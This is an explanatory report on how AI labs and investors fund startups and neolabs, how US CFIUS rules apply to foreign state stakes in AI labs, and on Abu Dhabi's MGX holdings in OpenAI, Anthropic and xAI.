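Startups can also get much of the help without selling shares. Capital Brief's *OpenAI launches startup program with six VCs* describes an Australian programme in which OpenAI offers free credits, workshops and help from its engineers through local venture firms. The labs' funds are therefore partly a way to win customers.

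### What the labs learn in return

Anthropic does not take shares in Anthology startups. According to Dailymotion's *Anthropic and Menlo Ventures Launch $100 Million Anthology Fund*, Anthropic expects the startups' feedback to help improve its products. The credits it gives them cost it very little. If Menlo spread the $100 million over a hundred startups, Anthropic would give away $2.5 million in credits, about 0.015% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

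A startup that tests an unreleased model on real work can find faults that the lab's own tests miss. It also shows the lab what customers will pay for, which is more sensitive because the labs sell their own products. A Google product manager who spends months helping a startup will learn much about its plans, and Google might later build something similar. Google's two descriptions of the programme list what startups receive but don't cover how Google's staff may use what they learn. This isn't evidence that a lab has copied a startup it supported, but a founder would be wise to ask for written limits on that use before sharing plans.

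Labs also hope startups will keep using their models. When the OpenAI fund was smaller, Clark reported in *OpenAI Dangles Perks and Early Access to Win Investments in AI Startups* that its investments could tie young companies to OpenAI's models and Microsoft's cloud. Everything Startups' *OpenAI Startup Fund* notes that the fund does not require companies to build on OpenAI's models, and Anthology does not require Claude. Free credits and help from a lab's engineers may be enough to persuade startups to use its models anyway. But a startup can often switch models fairly easily, so the tie is probably weak unless the startup's product relies on something only one lab offers.

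### Forty neolabs and $40 billion

The largest investments in AI startups go to neolabs. Radical Ventures, a Canadian venture firm, defines a neolab as a startup "focused on long-term technical breakthroughs", typically founded by researchers and engineers from leading AI companies or universities. The firm counts more than 40 that have together raised about $40 billion. Safe Superintelligence, which the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever announced in June 2024, raised $1 billion within four months. Less than a year later, it was valued at $32 billion and still had no public roadmap.

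Many neolabs are testing alternatives to the way frontier labs build models. AMI Labs and World Labs expect models that learn only from text to reach a limit, so they train on video and other data about the physical world. Ineffable Intelligence, which also has state backers, wants AI to learn by trial and error in simulations. Others are working on models that keep learning after their initial training or that help improve their own design.

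Well over half of a neolab's spending typically goes to compute for training and running models. Radical argues that guaranteed access to compute for several years has replaced money as the main constraint, which helps explain why Nvidia invests in more of these companies than any venture firm does. This constraint is also the best argument for AMP's model, since funding alone does not help a lab that cannot find chips to rent.

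Radical has a business interest in these figures because it has invested in World Labs, Periodic Labs and several other companies it discusses, and its article ends by inviting neolab founders to get in touch. A large total makes the field look established, and a definition that relies on the words "typically" and "leading" leaves room to add companies. Radical's dates are also inconsistent, because it starts the boom in June 2024 and spreads the $40 billion over the next three years, a period that has not yet ended. Its comparison with early funding for OpenAI and Anthropic implies that neolabs raised about $37 billion of the total in the latest year alone.

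The $40 billion also overstates how much investors have put into AGI. Radical estimates that neolabs pursuing general intelligence raised $15 billion of it, which suggests that most of the rest went to labs with narrower aims, such as biology or robotics. By comparison, the frontier labs had raised nearly $400 billion.

Radical says it expects most neolabs to fall short of the frontier. In its middle scenario, a larger company absorbs the team. Sometimes that company hires the researchers and licenses the technology without buying the lab, which can leave investors with little. A small chance of success can still justify the price. An investor who buys at a $32 billion valuation and expects the lab to be worth $1 trillion if it succeeds and nothing if it fails breaks even with a 3.2% chance of success, before accounting for delay or dilution from new shares.

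### How much of this is new

Most of these funds are ordinary venture capital. PSP Investments' *Radical Ventures Launches USD $350 Million VC Fund focused on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes an AI fund, backed by Canadian pension money, that predates ChatGPT by more than three years. AIX Ventures, which Shaun Johnson co-founded before 2024, had the AI researchers Pieter Abbeel and Chris Manning as investing partners in its first fund, of $50 million. Cortical Ventures (2022) also raised $50 million and advertised the support of "AI luminaries". The Anthology Fund followed the iFund, which Apple and the venture firm Kleiner Perkins started in 2008 for developers building iPhone apps.

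A fund whose strategy depends on AGI should have to change it if its managers stopped expecting AGI. In that case, AGI House Ventures could still keep nearly everything it owns, and 3C could keep buying data-centre suppliers while demand held up. 224 Ventures looks for research teams that can build models cheaply, and its $100 million valuation limit would rule out most of the famous neolabs. Investing in Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion would be much harder to justify without expecting AGI. But Radical lists the general venture firms Sequoia and Lightspeed among the most active investors in model developers, so much of the money for the boldest AGI bets comes from firms that are not AGI-focused funds.

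Accelerators for AI safety and security startups, such as Seldon, depend on AGI in a different way, because tools for monitoring or containing AI systems will have a larger market if those systems become powerful and hard to control. The startups can also find customers today, since businesses already need to secure the AI agents they use. Frontier labs are obvious buyers, but a startup that depends on a lab for revenue may find it harder to criticise that lab's safety practices.

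AMP differs most clearly from ordinary venture capital. Venture firms have long introduced startups to suppliers, but AMP arranges the supply of compute itself. It can offer compute at cost because it also hopes to profit from its shares in the startups. A lab considering the offer would need to know whether it would keep its access to the grid if it later raised money from another investor.

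## What US law lets a foreign state investor obtain

When a foreign government buys shares in an American AI lab, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) may be able to review the purchase, depending largely on the rights that come with the shares. CFIUS is a group of government departments chaired by the Treasury Secretary. It can clear a deal, attach conditions or refer it to the president, who can block it or make the investor sell.

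### When CFIUS can review a small stake

CFIUS can review any deal that could give a foreign investor control of a US business. Control means the power to decide important matters such as budgets, senior appointments and major contracts, and even an investor with few shares can have it. In one example in the federal regulations (eCFR, *Control*), a foreign fund buys 7% of a company's voting shares along with the right to terminate its significant contracts. The fund controls the company, while another investor with 13% and one of seven board seats does not.

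In 2018 Congress extended CFIUS's powers to some stakes that give no control. The regulations call these "covered investments" and set no minimum size for them. As FindLaw's *Covered investment* sets out, the investment must give the foreign investor at least one of three things:

1. access to material non-public technical information;
2. a seat on the board, an observer's place, or the right to nominate a director;
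3. involvement, beyond voting shares, in substantive decisions about critical technologies, sensitive personal data or critical infrastructure.

The company must also be a "TID US business" (short for technology, infrastructure and data). FindLaw defines this as a company that develops or makes critical technologies, performs certain functions for critical infrastructure, or holds sensitive personal data of US citizens.

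For an AI lab, technical information means what someone would need to design, develop or test a critical technology. This could include details of how the lab trains its models but would not include its quarterly accounts. FindLaw's *Material nonpublic technical information* gives the example of a company that tells a 5% investor when it has finished a prototype. That notice does not count as technical information if it contains no technical details.

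Substantive decisions include research budgets, supply arrangements and strategic partnerships, according to the definitions that CustomsMobile reprints. In one example, an investor owns 4% of a port operator and can approve which customers use the terminal, which counts as involvement in substantive decisions. Approving which customers get a lab's new model would probably count too, if a state fund had that right.

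A stake that gives neither control nor any of the three rights is outside CFIUS's powers. The regulations also expressly exempt a stake of up to 10% of the votes from review for control if the investor holds it "solely for the purpose of passive investment". To qualify, the investor must have none of the three rights and no plan to take control. It can still vote its shares and buy more in later rounds to keep its percentage. If the company later offers it a board seat, CFIUS can review that change even if the investor buys no more shares.

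Some investors from close allies are exempt from the rules on covered investments, but deals that could give them control of a US business are still subject to review. In 2022 the listed allies were Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, with no Gulf states among them.

State money can also reach a lab through a private fund, as it may have done through AMP. eCFR's *Specific clarification for investment funds* lets a foreign limited partner sit on the advisory board of an American-run fund without triggering a review, but only if the partner has no power over the fund's investment decisions, cannot dismiss the general partner on its own, and has none of the three rights in the companies the fund invests in.

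### When a state investor must file

Most filings with CFIUS are voluntary, although it can investigate deals that nobody reported to it. eCFR's *Mandatory declarations* (August 2026 text) requires the parties to file in two cases, at least 30 days before completing the deal.

The first exception, for state investors, applies when the investor is acquiring at least 25% of the votes in a TID business and a single foreign state holds at least 49% of the votes in the investor. If a general partner runs the investor, the 49% refers to the state's interest in the general partner, according to eCFR's *Substantial interest*. A government could therefore supply nearly all of a fund's money without meeting the 49% threshold.

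A holding company between the government and the investor can also change whether the parties must file. Suppose a government owns 75% of a company that owns 51% of the investor. The regulations treat a parent with at least half the votes as owning all of its subsidiary, so the government's interest in the investor is 75%. If the holding company owns only 49% of the investor, the government's interest is 75% of 49%, or 36.75%, and the parties do not have to file under this rule.

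The second exception applies to both private and state investors and has no minimum stake. The parties must file if CFIUS can review the deal and the company makes a critical technology that it would need US permission to export to the investor. The regulation's example in which a 4% stake with an observer seat needs no filing is misleading, because it relies on a list of industries that the current rule no longer uses.

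### One fund, three stakes

Suppose a fund that belongs entirely to a Gulf state buys voting shares in an American lab, and the lab is a TID business.

| What the fund gets | Can CFIUS review it? | Must the parties file? |
|---|---|---|
| 2% and no special rights | No | No |
| 2% and a board observer | Yes, as a covered investment | Only if the lab makes a critical technology that it would need permission to export to the fund |
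| 26% and a board observer | Yes, and CFIUS may ask whether the fund has control | Yes |

The observer matters even at 26%, because the rule for state investors applies only to deals that CFIUS can already review. Read literally, the rule would not cover a 26% stake that gave no control and no special rights. A fund would be unwise to rely on that reading, because the stake is far above the 10% limit for the passive exemption, and 26% of the votes can amount to control if the other shareholders are small and scattered. Control would be harder to argue at Anthropic, where the founders' company already has a majority of the general vote.

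The 25% threshold hardly matters for the largest labs, because few investors could afford to reach it. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation, a quarter of the company would have cost about $241 billion, more than all sovereign wealth funds together invested in 2025, by Global SWF's count. Whether a state fund asks for a board observer or technical information matters more when it invests in such a lab.

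The fund has good reason not to ask for a board observer, since a passive fund gets the same return on its shares. CFIUS takes up to 30 days to assess a short declaration, and a full review and investigation can take 90 days or more. The fund also has to disclose who owns it, and CFIUS may impose conditions. The delay is a particular disadvantage in a popular funding round, where the lab can choose investors who will pay sooner.

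### Whether a frontier lab makes critical technology

A lab with a popular chatbot probably counts as a TID business because it holds sensitive data about its users. Sensitive data includes identifiable information about people's health, if the company has collected it on more than a million people in the past year. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, many of whom ask about their illnesses, could easily pass that number. CFIUS could then review an observer seat even if the lab made no critical technology.

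Whether a lab has critical technology still matters for the other rights. If it has none, access to its technical information can trigger a review only if the information concerns critical infrastructure, and an investor with a small stake never has to file. CFIUS defines critical technology mostly by reference to export controls. The definition covers military items, many items on the Commerce Department's control list, and "emerging and foundational technologies" that Commerce controls under a 2018 statute.

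In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule imposed export controls on the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of some advanced models. Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the lab. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* notes that the rule excludes models whose weights are public and closed models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Labs seldom publish how many operations they used in training, so outsiders often can't tell which models exceed that threshold.

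Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule and planned to rescind it, but it still had not rescinded the rule a year later. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that Commerce withdrew a replacement from White House review in March 2026. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the 2025 announcement was a rule that Commerce should have sent to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury concluded from this decision that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect.

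So a lab with a closed model above the limit probably makes critical technology under the CFIUS definition, even though Commerce does not enforce the control. The definition depends on whether an item is controlled and makes no exception for controls an agency chooses not to enforce. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a Gulf fund to file with CFIUS before taking an observer seat at such a lab. The law could also be read to mean that an unenforced control creates no real need for permission, but relying on that reading is risky.

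In June 2026, Commerce briefly required Anthropic to get export licences for two models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) lists the legal grounds, which include a section of the 2018 statute that also appears in the CFIUS definition of critical technologies. The two models therefore arguably met that definition until the controls were lifted. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Commerce lifted them at the end of the month. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog points out that Commerce could in principle have classified the models on its control list instead, which would have made it clearer to investors whether they were critical technologies.

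A new control does not require the parties to file for a deal they have already signed. In the regulation's example, an investor agrees to buy 10% of a company, and the government adds one of the company's products to the military list before the sale closes. The parties do not have to file, though CFIUS may still be able to review the deal.

### Faster reviews for trusted investors

President Trump's America First Investment Policy of February 2025 called for more scrutiny of Chinese investment and a "fast track" for investors from allied and partner countries. HSF Kramer's *Observations on the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) notes that under the policy those investors are expected to "avoid partnering with United States foreign adversaries". The resulting Known Investor Program would let them give CFIUS information about themselves before they have a deal to file.

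CFIUS has tested its proposed Known Investor Program since May 2025 with some of its most frequent filers, from several countries, who answer a long questionnaire in confidence. According to Hughes Hubbard's *CFIUS Seeks Public Input on Proposed Known Investor Program*, the proposed conditions for entry are a history of filings, a clean compliance record, and limited ties to adversary countries through an investor's owners, managers, staff and suppliers. The government expects to start the programme in 2027 (Fitzgerald 2026, *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says*).

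No Gulf fund is publicly known to have joined the pilot, but CFIUS does not name the participants, so some may well have. Gulf funds that also invest in China could struggle to meet the condition on adversary ties, depending on how strictly CFIUS applies it.

The programme does not change which deals CFIUS can review, so it offers little to a passive investor, who has nothing to file. But it could make an observer seat or technical information easier to obtain, and some funds that now stay passive might start asking for them.

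Faster reviews also carry some risk. CSIS's *Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS* warns that even an investor from an allied country can give an adversary access. It cites a German drug company that tried to buy another German company with US operations. CFIUS raised concerns because the buyer belonged to a Chinese investment firm. Swift and Soh (2026), in *Strengthening Transparency, Eligibility, and Jurisdictional Scope in Foreign Investment Reviews*, welcome quicker reviews for trusted investors, provided that CFIUS can still address security risks.

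### Contracts that the share rules miss

CFIUS can review covered investments, changes in an investor's rights, arrangements designed to avoid review, and deals that give a foreign investor control. Ordinary commercial contracts fall outside these categories. In the earlier hypothetical deal, CFIUS could review the state fund's 2% stake because the fund has a board observer, but it could not normally review the energy ministry's separate contract with the lab. If the fund gave up its observer, the government could keep the contract without filing anything with CFIUS.

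Critics say this means the law screens the less valuable kind of access. A government that runs a lab's newest models in its own departments can learn much more about what the models do than an observer who hears about the lab's plans at a few meetings a year. The lab may also come to depend on the country's electricity and data centres.

Defenders of the rules can answer that they do cover some contracts. A contract that lets an investor decide important matters for the lab can amount to control. CFIUS can also act when an investor splits one deal into two to avoid review, though officials would have to show that this was the purpose. Using a model also reveals much less than the technical information needed to build one would.

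They also answer that Congress deliberately left this job to export controls. An early version of the 2018 law would have let CFIUS review technology transfers through joint ventures and similar arrangements. Technology companies objected that the committee would end up reviewing routine business, and Congress strengthened export controls instead.

This division of labour is reasonable only if the export controls cover the access in question, and for models they mostly do not. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export, and that a bill to let Commerce regulate remote access is still pending. Chips need licences, but Commerce can be generous with them, as when it promised in July 2026 to "favorably review" applications involving Abu Dhabi's MGX (*Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026)).

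The America First policy is stricter than the regulations on this point. It is open to passive investment from every country, but it does not treat a stake as passive if the investor gets non-public access to a company's products or services, and not just its technology. Early use of an unreleased model seems to be such access. The policy did not amend the regulations, though, so a fund with that access can still count as passive under them.

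### The British alternative

Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 depends more on the size of a stake than US law does. Investors, British or foreign, need approval before they take more than 25% of a company that does certain kinds of work in sensitive sectors, including AI. A deal completed without that approval is void. Ministers can also review a smaller stake if it gives the investor material influence over the company's policy. An observer seat might help to show such influence, but it does not automatically bring a deal under review, whereas in the United States it can. The Act also applies to assets such as intellectual property. In 2022 the government used it to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company that was not buying any shares. A similar power in the United States would let CFIUS review a foreign government's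 licence to a lab's technology even if that government owned none of the lab.

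## Abu Dhabi's MGX and its stakes in three rival labs

MGX, an investment company that Abu Dhabi set up in March 2024, owns shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. It has joined several of the largest private funding rounds on record but has rarely published how much it paid or what it received besides shares.

### A fund chaired by the national security adviser

Abu Dhabi, the capital and largest emirate of the United Arab Emirates, gets much of its wealth from oil. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi's $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026) traces the idea for MGX to 2023, shortly after the launch of ChatGPT. According to G42's *Abu Dhabi Launches Comprehensive Global Investment Strategy on Artificial Intelligence*, a government AI council created MGX with Mubadala and G42 as founding partners. Mubadala is a sovereign wealth fund with about $385 billion, and G42 is an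 Abu Dhabi AI and cloud computing company. Mubadala bought a stake in G42 in 2020, according to SWFI's *Abu Dhabi Founds AI Investor MGX* (2024).

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, chairs both MGX and the council that created it. The council is responsible for Abu Dhabi's policies on AI research, infrastructure and investment, according to The National (2024). Mint (2025) describes Tahnoon as the head of a $1.5 trillion empire of wealth funds and companies that includes G42. The chief executives of Mubadala and G42 both joined MGX's first board.

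The National has described MGX as a private investment firm, while MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Abu Dhabi's MGX Closes $49B AI Fund, Exceeding Target* calls it state-owned. Neither gives the size of each founding partner's stake. "State-backed fund" is the safest description, since the state owns one partner and a senior official chairs the board. MGX isn't an AGI-focused fund, because its published strategy of buying chip companies, data centres and AI software could succeed without AGI.

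When MGX launched, Tahnoon called it a "national champion" that would help make the UAE a home for technology companies and talent. The Circuit's *Abu Dhabi's MGX envisions $10 billion in annual spending on AI* describes the aim as turning oil wealth into technological influence. Both are reasons to doubt that financial return is the only motive, though MGX's chief executive, Ahmed Yahia Al Idrissi, previously ran Mubadala's direct investments. Buying into three competitors is an equally sensible hedge for an investor who can't tell which will win and for a government that wants to be on good terms with the winner, so the portfolio is weak evidence of which motive matters more.

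### Outside money under an Emirati manager

In July 2026 MGX announced that its first fund, MGX Fund I, had closed with $49 billion in commitments, above its $45 billion target. The National's *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund* (2026) reports that the investors came from the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe. Dina (2026), in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*, cites Bloomberg's description of them as regional sovereign wealth funds, global pension funds and large institutions. Dina treats the whole sum as outside money, which may overstate the outside share because "regional" sovereign funds could include Abu Dhabi's own.

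Dina also presents the fund as a change of direction for an emirate that used to invest its own wealth, but the legal structure is older than that suggests. ADGM's *MGX Fund I LP*, an entry in the public register of Abu Dhabi's financial centre, shows that MGX set up the fund as a limited partnership on 8 May 2024, two months after its own launch. ADGM's *MGX I CO-INVESTMENT LP* shows that it set up a second partnership for co-investment the same day. Such partnerships usually let some investors put extra money into particular deals.

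Suppose a Canadian pension fund commits $500 million to MGX's Fund I. MGX asks for the money as it finds investments, decides what to buy and votes the shares. If it buys part of an American lab, the lab deals with MGX and may never learn the pension fund's name. Canadian money, and perhaps money from American institutions too, would reach a US lab through a manager in Abu Dhabi.

This gives Abu Dhabi a larger position than its own money would buy. Private fund managers also usually keep about a fifth of their investors' profits, though MGX has not published its terms. The Canadian money would not make the fund less Emirati under US mandatory filing rules, which count a state's interest in the general partner.

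The outside investors in MGX's Fund I have to trust MGX on price. The fund had backed 14 companies by July 2026, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East lists the data-centre company Khazna among them. MGX's founding partners, G42 and Mubadala, had built up Khazna together. If the fund bought Khazna shares from either of them, a higher price benefited the seller at the expense of the fund's other investors. Funds often manage this conflict with an independent valuation or their limited partners' consent, but neither the price nor any such safeguard is public.

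MGX has also invested heavily in the infrastructure labs depend on. It backed Stargate, the US data-centre venture of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle, and joined BlackRock and other partners in buying Aligned Data Centers for about $40 billion. MENA Startup Digest's *Abu Dhabi's MGX Doubles Down on AI* (2026), based on a government press release, says MGX expects its portfolio companies to have contracts for more than eight gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026. MGX's other holdings include TikTok's US joint venture, the software company Databricks and Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of Google DeepMind.

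### Large rounds and undisclosed shares

MGX first invested in OpenAI in October 2024, in a round that Trends MENA puts at $6.6 billion. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) describes most of MGX's later investments. The table gives the total size of each round, and MGX supplied only part of each total.

| Date | Lab | Whole round | Valuation | MGX's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
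| October 2024 | OpenAI | $6.6 billion | $157 billion | Investor |
| 2025 | OpenAI | $40 billion | $300 billion | Investor |
| January 2026 | xAI | $20 billion | Not announced | Investor |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | $30 billion | $380 billion | Co-lead |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | $122 billion | $852 billion | Co-lead |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | $65 billion | $965 billion | Investor |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | $81.3 billion public offering (up to $93.5 billion with the underwriters' option) | $83 a share | Buyer |

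The list is incomplete. MGX already owned some of Anthropic before February 2026, and it described its March 2026 investment in OpenAI as its fifth follow-on, which, taken literally, makes it MGX's sixth investment in the company. Some of the missing deals may have been purchases of shares from employees or earlier investors, which bring the lab no new money. The xAI stake has since become part of a holding in SpaceX, which acquired xAI and then went public.

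MGX has not said how much it invested in any of these rounds, though it did disclose the $2 billion it put into the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

MGX, a co-lead of OpenAI's March round, was one of about two dozen institutions that together supplied about $9 billion, so it provided at most about 7% of the round. An equal share would have been roughly $375 million, though a co-lead usually invests more than most. A co-lead also typically helps set the price and attract other investors, which can be valuable to a lab, but the title is a poor guide to how much it invested.

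MGX had a smaller role in the May round. The announcement names six co-leads and lists MGX among the other significant investors (GIC, 2026). Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) reports that the investment strengthened MGX's position in a company that had at first ruled out Gulf money. The investment probably gave MGX more shares, but whether it raised MGX's percentage stake depends on the undisclosed amount, because Anthropic issued new shares to every investor in the round.

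The Circuit reports that MGX plans to spend about $10 billion a year across its whole portfolio. If it was investing at roughly that pace in early 2026, it must have contributed only a small part of the $172 billion raised in the three rounds it joined between January and March.

### A $20 billion gain on paper

An investor who put $1 billion into Anthropic in February 2026, at a post-money valuation of $380 billion, got about 0.26% of the company. The May valuation of $965 billion included $65 billion of new money, so the existing shares were worth $900 billion, or 2.37 times the February valuation. The February investment had therefore grown to about $2.4 billion in three months. Dividing $965 billion by $380 billion would overstate the growth by counting the new investors' cash as a gain.

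Even 2.37 is slightly too high. It would be right only if Anthropic had issued no shares between the two rounds, and companies regularly issue shares to employees. Forge Global, a marketplace for shares in private companies, lists prices of $259.14 and $589.01 for what appear to be the February and May rounds, which would make the May share price 2.27 times the February one.

Anthropic's listing gave MGX's stake a public price. 界面's *Anthropic创纪录IPO助阿布扎比AI投资机构MGX浮盈200亿美元* (2026) reports that Anthropic began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, having sold 980 million shares at $83 each, excluding the underwriters' option to sell more. The shares closed that day at $97.17. Varghese reports that an MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg the company's unrealised gain was then about $20 billion. That equals two years of MGX's planned spending.

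The figure comes from MGX, which has an interest in publicising gains because it now raises money from other investors. It also isn't enough to work out how much of Anthropic MGX owns. If the shares had tripled in value on average, MGX would have paid $10 billion for a stake worth $30 billion, but if they had risen fivefold, it would have paid $5 billion for a stake worth $25 billion. The spokesperson said that investing over several rounds had given MGX an attractive average valuation, without saying what it was.

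On 25 November the shares traded as low as $73.85, 24% below the first day's close, which cut MGX's gain from $20 billion to about $15 billion at most. The stake had been worth more than $20 billion, because its value included what MGX had paid as well as the gain, so a 24% fall reduced it by at least $4.8 billion.

Bloomberg reported that MGX had also bought more shares in the public offering. Any shares it bought at $83 were up 17% at the end of the first day and down 11% at the low of 25 November. These shares can't have added much to the $20 billion unless MGX bought an enormous number of them. MGX gave no comparable figure for OpenAI or xAI, so the Anthropic gain is a poor guide to how well its lab investments have done overall.

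### OpenAI's condition on investors who back rivals

A shareholder in three competing labs could learn things from one that would help another. This gives each lab a reason to share less with MGX, and OpenAI had already raised the issue in the first round MGX joined.

*OpenAI asks investors to avoid five AI startups including Sutskever's SSI* (Hu, Tong and Cai, 2024) cites unnamed sources who said that OpenAI had asked its new investors not to fund five companies: Anthropic, xAI, Safe Superintelligence, the search startup Perplexity and Glean, which makes search tools for businesses. The request was not legally binding, and it exempted past investors and the investments they had already made. S&P Global (2024) lists MGX among the investors in that OpenAI funding round.

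A Financial Times report, which OODA Loop excerpts, made the request sound more like a condition of buying shares. A person with knowledge of the deal told the newspaper that OpenAI had offered investors an allocation on the understanding that "you can't commit to our competitors". Demand for shares exceeded supply, so OpenAI was well placed to insist.

Musk and xAI argued in court that OpenAI and its investor Microsoft had organised an illegal boycott. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, denied under oath that anyone had to avoid funding rivals to invest in OpenAI. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) quotes his account. He said OpenAI told certain investors who were due to receive its confidential information on an ongoing basis that it would end their access if they made "non-passive investments" in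 its competitors. Altman said he understood this to be standard in the industry.

The court denied the injunction in March 2025. It gave the press reports little weight because they were hearsay, and xAI admitted that it could not supply a declaration from any investor. The judge did not decide which account was true.

Altman's account deserves more weight than an anonymous quotation because he gave it under oath and could be prosecuted for lying, but he had an obvious interest in describing the request mildly. Evidence from Musk's case suggests that OpenAI's leaders had at least considered something stronger. *Highlights musk v altman openai*, techyes' copy of a column from The Verge, reproduces messages about asking new investors for a "soft promise" to avoid competitors. In one, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman considers inviting Stripe co-founder Patrick Collison to buy shares on condition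 that he not invest in rival developers of large models. The messages seem to date from before March 2023, so they don't contradict Altman's sworn account of the 2024 round.

MGX later invested in two of the five companies, and it co-led Anthropic's February 2026 round. If MGX had been receiving OpenAI's confidential information, Altman's rule would have required OpenAI to stop sending it unless those investments counted as passive. The court's order doesn't define "non-passive". Co-leading a round could arguably count as active, because a co-lead may negotiate terms on behalf of others. A shareholder with no board seat and no say in the business could also arguably be passive, however it bought its shares. MGX may never have had a right to the information, in which case the rule would not have affected it.

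MGX was still able to buy more of OpenAI, whatever happened to its access to information. In March 2026, a month after Anthropic named it as a co-lead, MGX co-led OpenAI's $122 billion round. That is hard to reconcile with a strict ban on backing rivals, at least by 2026. OpenAI may have relaxed its policy as rounds grew and fewer investors could afford them, or may never have applied it to MGX.

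A state fund benefits from staying passive under both OpenAI's condition and US investment law. If MGX holds shares in Anthropic without a board seat or technical information, it is less likely to face a CFIUS review and has a better case for keeping any information it gets from OpenAI. But "passive" may mean something different in OpenAI's condition than in US law, so a lawyer would want to see OpenAI's contract before relying on the argument about OpenAI's information.

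US competition law also limits the board representation MGX could seek. The Clayton Act generally bars one person from serving as a director or officer of two competing companies. MGX therefore could not place the same executive on the boards of OpenAI and Anthropic, and sending two different people might still attract regulators' attention. Microsoft gave up its non-voting observer seat at OpenAI in July 2024 after competition authorities began examining the arrangement. Microsoft had invested far more in OpenAI than MGX had, and MGX, with shares in three rival labs, would probably find an observer seat at least as hard to defend.

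### Which rights MGX has

| Right | Evidence that MGX has it |
|---|---|
| One vote per Class A share in Anthropic | Anthropic documented the right, and Bloomberg reported that MGX bought shares in the offering |
| OpenAI's confidential information | Altman documented access for "certain investors" without naming MGX |
| A guaranteed place in later rounds | None beyond its repeated investments, which need no such right |
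| A board seat or observer at any of the three labs | None |
| Early models, computing power or other access terms | None |

MGX's votes in Anthropic give it little influence because the founders' company has 50.1% of the general vote, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A holder with 2% of all the other votes would have just under 1% of the total. The exhibits to the filing that Rijo describes include an investors' rights agreement, but that doesn't show that MGX received anything other large investors did not.

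The blank rows may reflect secrecy as much as a lack of rights, especially at OpenAI, which is still private. Still, MGX has good reasons not to seek a board seat or technical information, and the three labs have good reasons to refuse because they compete with each other. The clearest access term in MGX's published deals benefits a lab, giving Mistral priority use of the computing capacity in Campus AI, its French data-centre venture with MGX and the state bank Bpifrance.

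A lab that sent MGX confidential information would have to consider who else might see it. The founding board included the head of G42, which develops AI itself, and the chair advises the UAE government on security. There is no public evidence that either has passed on a lab's secrets. A careful lab would still want a contract limiting who at MGX can read its documents, and would be wise to leave technical details out of them.

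Formal rights may also matter less to MGX than to an ordinary fund. The Circuit notes that Tahnoon and the UAE's president met Altman in Abu Dhabi in 2025. Altman had commercial reasons to attend even without MGX's shareholding, because the UAE can offer OpenAI electricity, land and a government customer.

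## Anthropic's acceptance of state investors

In 2024 Anthropic, one of the three labs MGX has bought into, refused Saudi money on national security grounds. A year later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff that the company would seek investment from the Gulf. By the time Anthropic listed in November 2026, state investors from Abu Dhabi, Qatar and Singapore had bought shares.

### Who bought FTX's shares

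The cryptocurrency exchange FTX bought about 8% of Anthropic for $500 million in 2021 and went bankrupt the following year. The managers of its estate sold the shares in 2024 to repay customers. In March 2024, CNBC reported that Anthropic had told the bankers running the sale it would not accept Saudi money, but had not ruled out other sovereign funds such as Abu Dhabi's Mubadala. Semafor later wrote that Anthropic had at first ruled out all money from the region, which overstates the restriction.

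The estate's court filings identified the buyers, the largest of which was ATIC Third International Investment, a Mubadala company that paid about $500 million. Hussain Sajwani, chairman of the Dubai property developer DAMAC, also put in $50 million of private money, according to Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic*. The estate sold about two-thirds of FTX's stake for $884 million and the rest a few months later for about $452 million. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* mistakenly gives the first sum as the price of the whole stake.

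Abu Dhabi first used state money to buy Anthropic shares in March 2024, but it bought them from FTX, so Anthropic received no money from the sale. This is partly why accounts differ on when Abu Dhabi first invested. EnterpriseAM described the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) as Anthropic's only known Middle Eastern backer before February 2026, which overlooks the FTX sale. QIA was the first Gulf state fund known to have put money into the company itself, in September 2025.

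The Mubadala company paid $500 million for about 3% of Anthropic. New shares issued in four later funding rounds and the public offering would have cut that to about 2%, worth some $22 billion at the offering price. The true figure is probably lower, because Anthropic also issued shares to employees and to Amazon and Google, and Mubadala may have sold some. Mubadala is also a founding partner of MGX, so adding this holding to MGX's could count the same shares twice. By the same calculation, Sajwani's shares would be worth at most about $2.2 billion at the offering price, so his $3 billion valuation seems high.

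### Amodei's case for Gulf money

Anthropic raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of $61.5 billion in March 2025. Amodei explained the change of policy in a message to staff that Wired obtained and published that July. He wrote that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and he thought Anthropic could raise many billions there. Without some of that money, he wrote, the company would find it substantially harder to stay at the frontier.

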